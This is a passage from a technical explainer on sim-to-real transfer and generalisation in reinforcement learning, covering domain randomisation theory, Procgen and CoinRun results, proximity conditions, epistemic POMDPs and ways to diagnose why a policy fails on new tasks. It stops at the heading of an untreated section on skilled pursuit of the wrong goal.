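Wrong physics in a simulator is a dynamics shift. A simulator with unrealistic images may still have the right dynamics, but the policy receives different images on the real robot and may choose another action in the same physical state. In effect, the robot and the simulator then run different policies. The simulation lemma doesn't cover this case because it compares one fixed policy under two sets of dynamics.

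Jain and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of error by mixing simulation with reality. In one test, the policy saw real images, but at each step the real arm moved to the position the simulated arm had reached, and performance did not drop. In another, the policy saw simulated images while the simulated arm copied the real arm's movements, and performance fell by about 25% across three tasks.

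They conclude that the images were the main source of error. But the first test simulated only the arm's motion, and the arm still handled real objects. The second test used simulated objects and measured success in simulation, so errors in simulating how objects slide or collide may have caused part of the drop.

In Hickok's study, the simulator's wrong physics clearly mattered. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. Hickok attributes much of the poor real performance on these tasks to the real bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. The simulator also shrank many of the larger objects to 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size.

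Even correct weights and sizes would leave some error. *SILO* (2026), a study of robots that route cables, points out that simulators only approximate contact and soft materials. Simulated motor controllers also differ from real ones, and a simulated joint typically needs several time steps to reach the commanded position. To detect these errors, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying the same sequence of commands in the simulator and on the robot, then comparing the movements. The policy doesn't run during this test, so unrealistic images can't affect the result. When Jain and colleagues replayed commands, errors built up less if the commands specified joint positions instead of joint speeds.

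### Training for the worst dynamics

An engineer who doesn't know the robot's exact dynamics can train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst dynamics in a set U. A task with such a set is called a robust Markov decision process. The objective is

max over π of [min over M in U of V_M(π)]

where V_M(π) is the value of policy π under dynamics M. If U contains the robot's true dynamics, the policy earns at least this worst-case value on the robot. Enlarging U makes it more likely to contain the true dynamics, but can only lower the guaranteed value.

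Suppose a robot makes 100 trips carrying a cup across a floor that may be dry or slippery, and its cameras can't distinguish the two. A slow trip earns 0.6 on either floor. A fast trip earns 1 on a dry floor and 0 on a slippery one, because the robot drops the cup.

| Policy | Dry floor | Slippery floor | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always fast | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
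| One fast trip, then the better speed | 100 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 79.7 |

Robust training produces a policy of always moving slowly. This is optimal if the real floor is slippery, but on a dry floor the robot could have earned 100, so the value gap is 40. A single fast trip would have revealed which floor it was on. Robust training leaves out this test because it lowers the worst-case return from 60 to 59.4, even though it would raise the return on a dry floor by 40. Training to minimise the largest value gap, instead of maximising the lowest return, would favour the test.

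### Training across many simulators

In domain randomisation, engineers train a policy on many versions of the simulator to maximise its average return over them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, training an object detector on simulated scenes with random, unrealistic textures. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. To randomise the physics, engineers draw new values for properties such as friction and mass at the start of each training episode.

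In the cup example, suppose the two floors are equally common in training. A policy without memory, whose choice depends only on the present state, can't learn from a dropped cup. It does best on average by always going slowly, so its gap on a dry floor is again 40. A policy with memory can make one fast trip and adjust, which leaves a gap of 0 on a dry floor and 0.6 on a slippery one.

For a policy without memory, the result also depends on the mixture of simulators. If only 30% of the training floors are slippery, always going fast has the higher average, 70 against 60. A robot that always goes fast would score 0 on a real slippery floor, a gap of 60.

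Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory of this effect in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They assume M simulators, one of which matches the real machine exactly. Each training episode lasts H steps, with no discounting, and uses a simulator drawn at random. The agent is not told which one. The trained policy has the highest possible average return and can base its actions on everything observed so far in the episode. Its "sim-to-real gap" is the value gap on the real machine, except that the policy is optimal for a mixture of source tasks instead of one.

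Their proof starts by assuming that some policy falls short of the optimum by at most C in each of the M simulators. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C. No shortfall can be negative, so its shortfall in any one simulator is at most M × C, which it could reach only if it were optimal in all the others. In the cup example, M is 2 and C is 0.6, so the gap is at most 1.2.

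The remaining step is to find a policy with a small C. If any two simulators clearly differ in where at least one action leads, a policy can try those actions, identify which simulator it is in and then act optimally. The episode length H hardly affects how long the identification takes, so the gap grows only as a power of the logarithm of H.

If some simulators are nearly identical, the policy may never tell them apart, but confusing them then costs little. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is at most a constant times

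D√(M³H log(MH))

where D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other by the quickest policy. Apart from the logarithm, making an episode four times longer doubles the total loss and halves the loss per step. They also prove that for any policy there is a set of simulators in which the loss is at least a constant times √(DMH). So memory cannot remove the growth with √H in general. A policy without memory can do much worse, losing a fixed amount at every step, like the 0.4 per trip on the dry floor.

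The limit on D ensures that the agent can recover from its experiments. Suppose a fast trip on a slippery floor broke the robot. Testing the floor would earn 100 on a dry floor and nothing on a slippery one, an average of only 50, so even a policy with memory would always go slowly. The gap of 40 on a dry floor would grow in proportion to the number of trips. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap can grow this fast without a limit on D.

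Simulators used in practice have continuous settings such as friction, so each has infinitely many possible versions. The theorem for this case requires the policy's value to change smoothly with the settings near those of the real machine. Most of the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real machine, so making the range of one setting ten times wider can raise the bound about tenfold. The guarantee no longer holds if the range is too narrow to include the real machine.

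### How the theory compares with real robots

The bounds are too loose to predict success in a typical robot trial. The gap can't exceed H, so the bound for similar simulators is useful only if it is below H. With M = 10 and D = 10, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm, this requires H to be above D²M³ = 100,000 steps. Hickok's arm takes 30 actions per second, so 100,000 steps would take it almost an hour. Most of Hickok's trials had a limit of 30 seconds, or 900 steps.

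Experience with robots supports the requirement that the simulators include the real machine. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which randomising the dynamics was not enough to transfer a policy to a four-legged robot. The engineers first had to improve their model of its motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. Other projects adjust the range of randomisation during training. One widened it as the policy improved, and trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. A method called SimOpt adjusts the range until simulated movements match real ones.

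Hickok's demonstrations varied the lighting, camera, background and colour of the robot, but this could not correct for a bin of the wrong weight. The policies also learned by imitating demonstrations instead of maximising average return, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. Varied images didn't protect every model from new ones either. In simulation, Galaxea and GR00T N1.7 did as well with new backgrounds and robot colours as they did overall, but LaWAM's success rate fell from 39% to 18%.

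Recent methods for adapting to new dynamics use memory much as the theory suggests. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to summarise the last few states and actions for the policy. An earlier method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, trains its encoder using the simulator's physical settings, such as mass and friction. Xu and colleagues object that different settings can have the same effect, since a heavier load and higher friction both make a robot harder to accelerate. Their encoder instead produces similar summaries when the robot responds to actions in similar ways. They prove a bound on the policy's loss that is lower when small changes in the dynamics cause only small changes in the summary. Their method outperformed ones based on physical settings under severe shifts in dynamics, including shifts in the middle of an episode, but these tests were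 in simulation.

Engineers still have little guidance on how widely to randomise the simulator's parameters. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) proposes widening the range in stages. After each stage, the method compares several separately trained value estimates on a small set of data recorded on the target robot. If they differ by more than a chosen threshold, training continues with a wider range. This avoids running an unready policy on the robot, but similar estimates don't prove that the policy is good, since they could all be wrong in the same way.

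## Training on many tasks and testing on new ones

Randomising a simulator is one way to train a policy on many tasks, in the hope that it will also work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Researchers often measure success by the generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training tasks minus the average return on unseen ones. The generalisation gap can be large even when the value gap is small, and close to zero even when the value gap is large.

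### Contextual tasks and the generalisation gap

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of related tasks as a contextual Markov decision process. Each task has a context, such as the random seed of a game level or the mass of a robot. The context stays fixed during an episode and determines the rewards, the dynamics, the starting state and what the agent observes. Only the set of actions is the same across tasks. The agent trains on one set of contexts, and the experimenter tests it on another. In a zero-shot test the agent gets no further training, though its policy may depend on what has happened so far in the episode.

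In the single-state example from the beginning, the rewards for A and B are 1.0 and 0.8 in the source task and 0.7 and 0.9 in the target task, and γ is 0.9. In the table, the source is the only training task and the target is the only test task.

| Policy | Return in training | Return in the test | Generalisation gap | Loss in the test against the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
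| A or B at random | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 8 | 9 | −1 | 0 |

Of the 3 points that always A loses, 1 is lost because the new task is poorer and 2 because the policy is wrong for it. In general,

generalisation gap = (best return in training − best return in the test) + loss in the test − loss in training

where every term is an average over tasks, and a loss is the best achievable return minus the policy's own. For the random policy, this reads 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. Because the formula subtracts the loss in training, a badly trained policy can have a small gap. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about random policies, and recommend judging an algorithm mainly by its test return, with the gap as a secondary measure.

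If the training and test tasks are large random samples from the same distribution, the term in brackets is close to zero. The generalisation gap then roughly equals the test loss minus the training loss, so it matches the average value gap only if the policy is nearly optimal on its training tasks.

### CoinRun and the agent with unlimited levels

To separate these terms, a benchmark must report how much reward a good policy could get on the test tasks. Researchers can estimate this by training an agent on those tasks directly, or on an unlimited supply of tasks from the same distribution. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) used the second method with a game called CoinRun, which generates each level from a random seed. The agent runs past obstacles to a coin at the far end, and touching an obstacle ends the level. Each agent trained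 for 256 million steps, regardless of how many levels it trained on. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by two neural networks, Nature and the deeper IMPALA.

| Training levels | Nature, training | Nature, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
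| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

IMPALA trained on 500 levels has a generalisation gap of 18.9 points. The share of new levels it solves is 18.0 points lower than for IMPALA trained on unlimited levels, so here the gap is close to the loss. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later also used an agent trained on unlimited levels as the "gold standard" for agents trained on 500.

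After training on 16,000 levels, the Nature agent has a generalisation gap of only 1.7 percentage points, but its success rate on new levels is 10.7 points lower than that of the best IMPALA agent. Its value gap is therefore at least 10.7 points, ignoring sampling error, and most of that loss was already present on the training levels.

The generalisation gap and the value gap differ more in a harder variant, in which the agent collects coins scattered over platforms. After 2 billion steps on 25,600 levels, the agent scored 12.23 on the training levels and 12.21 on new ones. An agent trained for about 6 billion steps on unlimited levels scored 20. The generalisation gap was therefore almost zero, while the value gap was at least about 7.8. Scores on the training levels also rose as Cobbe and colleagues added levels beyond a certain number, which would be unusual in ordinary supervised learning.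 They suggest that easy levels prepared the agent for hard ones.

How many training levels an agent needs to generalise well depends on the game. IMPALA's generalisation gap fell below one point at 8,000 levels in CoinRun, but in randomly generated mazes it was still 11.7 points at 16,000 levels and fell below one point only at 64,000.

### Procgen and the random baseline

CoinRun became one of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Researchers usually train on 200 levels of a game and test on its full distribution. Generalising to new levels is still hard for current methods. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), most agents scored about 0.9 on the training levels, which is nearly optimal. Raising the image size from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels reduced the generalisation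 gap of one recent network, Impoola, from about 0.3 to 0.23. The older IMPALA network improved little at the higher resolution.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) adds the return from choosing actions at random on the same levels as a reference point at the bottom of the scale. It also compares two ways of running a trained policy. A sampled policy draws each action from its learned probabilities, while a greedy one always takes the most probable action. The table shows the results for heist, a game that gives a reward of 10 for solving a level and 0 otherwise.

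| Policy | Training levels | New levels | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| 8 million steps, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 8 million steps, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| 25 million steps, sampled | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The greedy policy has a smaller generalisation gap than the sampled one, but only because it does worse than chance on both sets of levels. Longer training, which also used more parallel copies of the game, more than doubled the sampled policy's generalisation gap. Its return on new levels hardly changed, so its value gap hardly changed either. The agent never did measurably better than chance on new levels, so the larger generalisation gap doesn't show that generalisation got worse.

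In another game, miner, the sampled policy scored 5.93 on new levels, the greedy policy 0.60, and random actions 1.17. Greedy play did better in fruitbot, so no fixed correction can convert between sampled and greedy scores. Keshari checked the code of twelve earlier projects. Eleven of them tested on new levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their standard agents. Nine did so without explicitly choosing to during evaluation.

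Keshari recommends that researchers state how the policy picks its actions, fix the evaluation's random seeds, choose the statistical tests in advance and report the random baseline on both the training levels and the new ones. Keshari's agents trained on a small budget and were weaker than standard agents, which may score differently. Comparing a policy with a random baseline can show that it has learned nothing useful for new levels, but measuring how much return it is missing requires a strong reference agent.

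### Buildings, robots and software tools

Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 simulated buildings of six types for their benchmark *Building2Building*, in which an agent controls a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning. In one experiment, they trained a separate specialist on each of 100 test houses as a reference for two general agents that had trained only on other houses. One of the general agents also received facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction.

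The specialists kept the temperature closest to the target, by a wide margin. The general agent that received the facts came second. Both general agents did reasonably well in most houses but failed badly in a few, while the specialists were consistent.

The specialists' advantage estimates the value gap without comparing training houses with test houses, so it doesn't matter whether one set is easier to heat. This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because training may not have made the specialists optimal. The agent that received facts about each house did better than the one that didn't, which suggests that some of the specialists' advantage comes from knowing the house.

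Adding training tasks also improved results in two recent papers. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), one controller learned to move 25, 50, 75 or 100 simulated robots with different bodies, and its return on unseen robots rose with the number of training robots. *Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar trend for language models that use software tools. As the number of training environments grew from 0 to 1,978, the average score in four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500.

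The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks within one environment does not generally improve performance across environments, because the agent still sees only one set of rules.

Most of these studies run the agent on many unseen tasks and average the results. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) proposes counting how often the states an agent visits violate a set of conditions called a certificate. This count can give more information about a run than success or failure does, but it isn't a return, so it doesn't measure the value gap.

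### The best single policy for a distribution

Even with unlimited training tasks, a value gap can remain if the agent can't tell which task it is facing. In *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Jinnai and colleagues (2018) study which fixed policy has the highest average value over a distribution of tasks. If only the rewards vary, it is the policy that is optimal for the average rewards, a result they credit to Ramachandran and Amir (2007). This holds because a fixed policy then has the same occupancy in every task, so its average value equals its value under the average rewards.

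Suppose the two tasks in the single-state example are equally likely. Both actions then have an average reward of 0.85, so every fixed policy has an average value of 8.5. An agent given the task's identity would average 9.5. The average value gap of a fixed policy is therefore 1, no matter how many tasks it was trained on.

An agent with memory can do better by choosing A first, because the reward of 1.0 or 0.7 reveals which task it is in. It then earns 10 in the source task and 0.7 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.8 in the target task, an average of 9.4. Abel and colleagues use the best policy that uses memory in this way as an upper limit on what an agent can achieve without being told the task. This policy is practical to compute only for small problems.

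They also prove that when rewards are never negative, the best fixed policy's average value is at least the probability of any one task times that task's optimal value. In the example this guarantees only 0.5 × 10 = 5, but for some distributions the best fixed policy's average exactly equals the limit. If 100 equally likely tasks each pay 1 for a different action and 0 for the rest, the optimal value of each task is 10, but every fixed policy averages 0.1.

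Averaging the tasks no longer works if their dynamics vary too. Suppose a goal lies behind one of two doors with equal probability, and reaching it ends the episode. In the averaged task, the first door leads to the goal half the time on every attempt, so trying it again after a failure looks worthwhile, but in the real tasks a door that has failed once will always fail. The best policy has to account for how likely each task is, given the state the agent has reached.

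When only the rewards vary and the agent can't see the context, a moderate number of training tasks may be enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward for an action over 100 sampled tasks has a standard error of at most 0.05. If every average were within 0.05 of its true value, then by the bound for reward shifts, the policy would lose at most 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1 against the best fixed policy, out of a maximum return of 10. This reasoning doesn't cover CoinRun, where the screen shows the agent which level it is in. The agent can memorise a separate response to every training level, and these responses may be useless on new levels.

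### Weak and strong proximity

It might seem that generalisation should be easy if the tasks are very similar and one policy is optimal for all of them. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that this is not enough. They consider tasks of H steps with the same states and actions, in which the total reward never exceeds 1. They define two conditions:

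- Weak proximity: between any two tasks, rewards differ by at most ξᵣ and next-state distributions by at most ξₜ in total variation distance. In addition, some deterministic policy is within α of optimal in every task, measured from the starting state.
- Strong proximity: the same limits apply, but the shared policy must be within α of optimal from every state.

In this setting, the simulation lemma shows that any policy's value differs by at most H(ξᵣ + ξₜ) between tasks. If ξᵣ and ξₜ are both much smaller than 1/H, the optimal policy for any one task is nearly optimal for all the others, so generalisation is easy. Generalisation starts to get hard when ξᵣ and ξₜ are about as large as 1/H.

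In the hard case Malik and colleagues construct, the agent turns left or right at every step and never returns to an earlier state. With H = 100, the tree of possible paths has 2⁴⁹ branches halfway down, about 560 trillion. Every branch contains one path whose rewards add up to 1. This path is the same in all tasks in only one branch, and its position changes from task to task in every other branch.

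Each task is easy to solve alone, because the agent can enter any branch, search for the first reward and follow the rewards to the end. But the path it finds will almost certainly be worth close to nothing in the next task, so the value gap is nearly 1, the largest possible. The shared path would earn 1 in every task, so weak proximity holds with α = 0. An algorithm can find that path only by looking for the one branch where the rewards stay in place from task to task.

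Malik and colleagues prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially with H or the number of features that describe a state and action, whichever is smaller. This holds even if sampling tasks doesn't count as a query and the algorithm can inspect any state directly. They prove a similar result for tasks with identical rewards and slightly different dynamics.

Strong proximity rules out this case, because an agent that starts in one of the other branches has no policy that works in all tasks. For tasks with the same deterministic dynamics, Malik and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that builds a policy one step at a time:

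1. Sample a set of tasks and try each action in all of them.
2. For each action, add its immediate reward to an estimate of the best return obtainable afterwards.
3. Average these totals over the tasks and keep the action with the highest average.

In the hard case, the algorithm fails at the first decision. In every task, the left and right branches both contain a path worth 1, so their average optimal values are the same. But these values come from different policies in different tasks, and there may be no single policy that achieves their average. The same problem occurs in the two single-state tasks, where the average optimal value is 9.5 but any fixed policy averages only 8.5. Under strong proximity, one policy comes close to the best return in every task, so the averages are a reliable guide.

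The guarantee holds however much the rewards differ between tasks, so a shared policy that is good from every state matters more here than similar rewards do. But "efficient" means only that the amount of sampling required doesn't grow exponentially. For H = 100 and two actions, the paper's formula requires about 8.3 million sampled tasks at each step to come within 0.1 of the best average value with 90% confidence. That figure assumes exact estimates and a shared policy that is exactly optimal (α = 0). If the policy is only within 0.001 of optimal, the guaranteed margin widens from 0.1 to 0.4. Malik and colleagues call the setting a toy one, and suggest that the exact condition for efficient generalisation lies somewhere between weak and strong proximity.

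### Why uncertainty changes the best policy

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that a policy can be optimal on every training task and still be the wrong choice for new tasks from the same distribution. In the paper's example, a robot must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. After enough training, it reads every training map perfectly, so using the map is optimal in all the training zoos. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it does better in new zoos by looking through the windows, even though this was never the best strategy in training.

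One experiment tested the idea with a guessing game based on pictures of clothing. The agent guesses what a picture shows, losing 1 point for each wrong guess, until it is right or the episode ends. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to give one fixed answer per picture. On a new picture, it was either right at once or repeated the same mistake until the episode ended. An agent that ruled out each wrong answer did much better on new pictures and no worse on the training pictures.

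Suppose an agent gives a new picture an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat, these chances are accurate, and an episode ends after 100 guesses.

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always guess shirt | −20 |
| Guess shirt with probability 2/3 and coat with probability 1/3 each time | −0.8 |
| Guess shirt, then coat if that is wrong | −0.2 |

The random strategy is the best one for an agent without memory. Ghosh and colleagues show that such an agent should guess each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, it should guess the likelier answer twice as often, because √0.8 is twice √0.2.

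The agent can't observe which rule for labelling pictures is true, because its limited training is compatible with several, even though the picture fully determines the answer and so the task is fully observable in the usual sense. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden information is the identity of the task itself. Each episode starts with a random draw of one complete set of rewards and dynamics from those that fit the training data, weighted by their probability. The agent must act without knowing which set was drawn. If the prior beliefs behind these probabilities are correct, a policy's average return in this model equals its expected return on the test.

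As in domain randomisation, the best policy generally needs memory. A policy without memory generally needs some randomness, so that it doesn't repeat the same mistake forever. The best policy may even take actions that are suboptimal in every possible task, as the robot does when it looks through the windows. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for one of the possible tasks can do arbitrarily worse than the best one. A policy trained with a general bonus for randomness can also do arbitrarily worse, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

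The LEEP method trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. On new Procgen levels, LEEP scored higher than the standard algorithm PPO in three games out of four and about the same in the other. The difference was most striking in mazes with only 50 training levels, where PPO's return on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline.

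Other experiments fit the argument. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that adding randomness to the agent's actions during training improved generalisation more than the other forms of regularisation they tried. Keshari's greedy policies do worse than chance in miner and heist, possibly because they repeat a failing sequence of moves that random play would eventually break. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not isolate the cause. Randomness can also be harmful, since greedy play does better in fruitbot.

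## Finding out why a policy fails on a new task

Two policies can have the same value gap for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot to carry parcels to a door with a green lamp above it, which in training is always the north door. In a new warehouse the robot earns almost nothing. There are at least four possible causes:

- The optimal behaviour really changed. The new owner rewards the robot for emptying the doorway instead, and nothing the robot observes indicates this.
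- The policy memorised its training states. The robot learned a separate sequence of turns for each training floor plan and gets stuck on a new one.
- The policy relied on a cue that no longer holds. The robot steered by a painted line, and the new floor has no line.
- The policy kept its skill but pursues another goal. The lamp and the door are now on the south side, but the robot drives smoothly to the north wall.

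A gap is unavoidable for a single policy only in the first case. In the other three, some policy would do well in both warehouses, but training found a different one. The causes can occur together, and the last two overlap, since a misleading cue can make a policy either behave clumsily or pursue the wrong target skilfully. A badly trained policy fails everywhere, so it makes sense to check the policy's loss on the source task first.

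### Changing one part of the task

One test is to change the rewards, the dynamics and the observations separately. If only the rewards change and the policy can't observe them, it behaves as before, so the whole gap comes from a change in what is optimal. If only the observations change and they still carry the same information, the best achievable return stays the same, so a source-optimal policy's value gap equals the drop in its return. A change in dynamics is harder to interpret because it can both change the optimal behaviour and take the policy to states it never encountered in training.

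A much-cited early test used Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. *Schema Networks* (Kansky et al., 2017) trained a standard algorithm, A3C, on the normal game and then tested it with the paddle a few pixels higher. A3C scored 0.6 on average when it received only images and 11.1 when it also received the positions of objects. The paper's own method, which learns rules for how objects interact and plans with them, scored 41.4.

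This experiment doesn't establish that policies that master Atari games break after a tiny shift, though Nikulski and colleagues cite it as evidence of that. The paper gives no score for A3C on the normal game, so we don't know how much its score dropped. A3C had also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later Atari studies use, so it may have played badly even without the shift. A higher paddle changes both the image and the time the ball takes to arrive, so the test doesn't separate the effect of new observations from the effect of new dynamics.

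In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested fully trained agents on modified Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. Their tool, HackAtari, edits a game's memory while it runs. For example, it can stop all the cars in Freeway, a game where a chicken must cross a road. If the best achievable return is at least as high in the easier game as in the original, a policy that is optimal for the original has a value gap at least as large as the drop in its return.

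IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games when they were changed, and the others lost even more. About 130 people each practised one game and then played its changed version, and average human scores rose in 13 of the 15. The people may have kept learning during their 15 minutes on the changed version, which the agents could not do. A change that makes a game easier can also lower the maximum score. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys makes the player safe but removes the points for punching them.

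In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so agents learn to use the paddle's height as a guide to the ball's height. If the opponent stands still after returning the ball, their performance falls. Maps of the pixels that influenced one such agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which wrongly suggested that the agent was tracking the ball.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance, so unfamiliar images explain only part of the failures.

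### Cues in the observations

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that rely on irrelevant parts of what they observe. In Sonic the Hedgehog, an agent responded to the timer and scoreboard, which change as the player advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are only about 10%, so the scoreboard was probably not the only cause of poor performance on new levels. The agent also responded to clouds and background textures, which move as the player does. In general, hiding one cue doesn't show that the policy has stopped using others.

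To isolate the effect, they built tasks with fixed dynamics and rewards, in which one part of the observation is the same function of the state in every level and the rest varies between levels. In a minimal version, the policy should output a number s. The screen shows s in one place and a second number in the background, which equals s in the training level and −s in the test level. A policy that outputs α times the first number plus (1 − α) times the second is perfect in training for every α, because the two numbers are equal. In the test it outputs (2α − 1)s, which is right only if α = 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, gives both numbers equal weight if it starts from zero, so α is 1/2 and the policy outputs 0 in the test whatever s is. Training on both levels would force α to be 1.

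Song and colleagues prove that a gap of this kind must remain in a one-step control problem. In longer simulated problems, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

They also tested memorisation directly by showing networks only the part that varies, so that nothing the networks learned could carry over to new levels. A small network could still learn 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA learned 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA couldn't learn even 2. The larger version generalised best in CoinRun, and the small network worst. This test measures how much a network can memorise, but not whether a particular policy has done so.

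Training scores are a poor guide to how a policy will do on new tasks. Sixteen networks all scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on the 100 CoinRun levels they were trained on, but between 2.5 and 6.5 on new levels. Measures based on the size of a network's weights or the confidence of its choices also predicted this gap poorly.

### Running every policy on every task

A cross-evaluation table gives the return of every trained policy on every task. This invented example has three of each:

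| Policy trained on | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 | Return on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Task 2 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Task 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The best return in each column is a lower bound on the optimal value, so the second policy loses at least 6 on task 1. One policy can do well on both tasks, since the first comes within 1 of the best known return on each. A change in the optimal behaviour therefore can't be the main cause of the loss. The next step is to look for memorisation, a misleading cue or a wrong goal.

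No policy in the table does well on both task 3 and another task. This suggests that the tasks conflict but doesn't prove it, since there may be a good shared policy that nobody has trained. Training one policy on two of the tasks would show that they don't conflict if it did well on both, but a failure could mean either that they conflict or that the training was inadequate.

### Brief retraining

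*Task Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning-based NAS Agents through Transfer Learning* (2024) tests transferred agents both unchanged and after further training. The agents search for neural network designs for various vision tasks. An agent trained on autoencoding (compressing images and reconstructing them) did poorly when run unchanged on the other tasks. But after a million steps of further training on the new task, every transferred agent outperformed those trained from scratch. A policy with a large zero-shot gap can therefore still have learned a good deal that is useful for the new task.

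Retraining an old policy can also work worse than learning from scratch. Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023), in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, retrained a policy for a simulated running robot on four changed tasks. The retrained policy did well on the task with the smallest change in joint damping. It did worse than learning from scratch on two tasks with stiffer joints and on one with a reversed reward that required running backwards.

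How quickly a policy recovers with further training on the new task doesn't show why it failed. A policy that used the wrong cue and one that pursued the wrong goal might both recover quickly. Slow recovery may mean that the new task's optimal behaviour is very different from the old one's, but it may also mean that the new rewards are hard to find or that earlier training has made the network harder to change.

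### Predicting transfer from advantages

Alam and colleagues' method uses the advantage of the old policy's actions in the target task. An action's advantage is the value of taking it once and then acting optimally, minus the value of acting optimally from the start. The advantage is the shortfall from the performance difference lemma with its sign reversed, so the advantages of the actions the old policy takes in the target task determine that policy's value gap.

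Advantages also show where a policy goes wrong. In a grid of four rooms, Alam and colleagues moved the goal and the doorways, then calculated e^A for each of the old policy's actions, where A is the advantage. This number is 1 for an optimal action and close to 0 for a very bad one. In one target task, all but the last four of the old policy's actions were useful guidance. In another target task, less like the original, the last thirteen actions were poor.

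Calculating exact advantages requires the optimal values of the target task, so they can't predict transfer in advance. The APT-RL algorithm estimates them while it learns the target task, and imitates the old policy more when the old policy's actions look better than the current policy's. In tests with three simulated robots, APT-RL learned faster on most tasks than an agent starting from scratch, and did about as well as that agent when the reward was the reverse of the original.

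Alam and colleagues use a separate measure to make a prediction before any transfer. They record random actions in both tasks, train one model to predict the source task's next states and another to predict its rewards, and measure each model's error on the target task's data. The two errors give separate estimates of the dynamics shift and the reward shift. For the running robot, the estimated dynamics shift rose steadily with the damping, and the estimated reward shift was largest for the reversed reward.

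Alam and colleagues justify the measure with a bound on the value gap that matches the doubled simulation lemma when the largest absolute reward is the same in both tasks. But the bound uses the largest differences between the tasks, whereas the measure averages errors over random actions. They acknowledge that random actions may not capture complex dynamics or rewards. Doubling every reward would give a large estimated reward shift but no value gap.

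The measure also doesn't take the policy into account. If a game's designer moves a coin but touching it still earns the same reward, the difference between the two tasks, measured with a good model of the game, will be almost zero, but a policy trained on the old version can still fail completely.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

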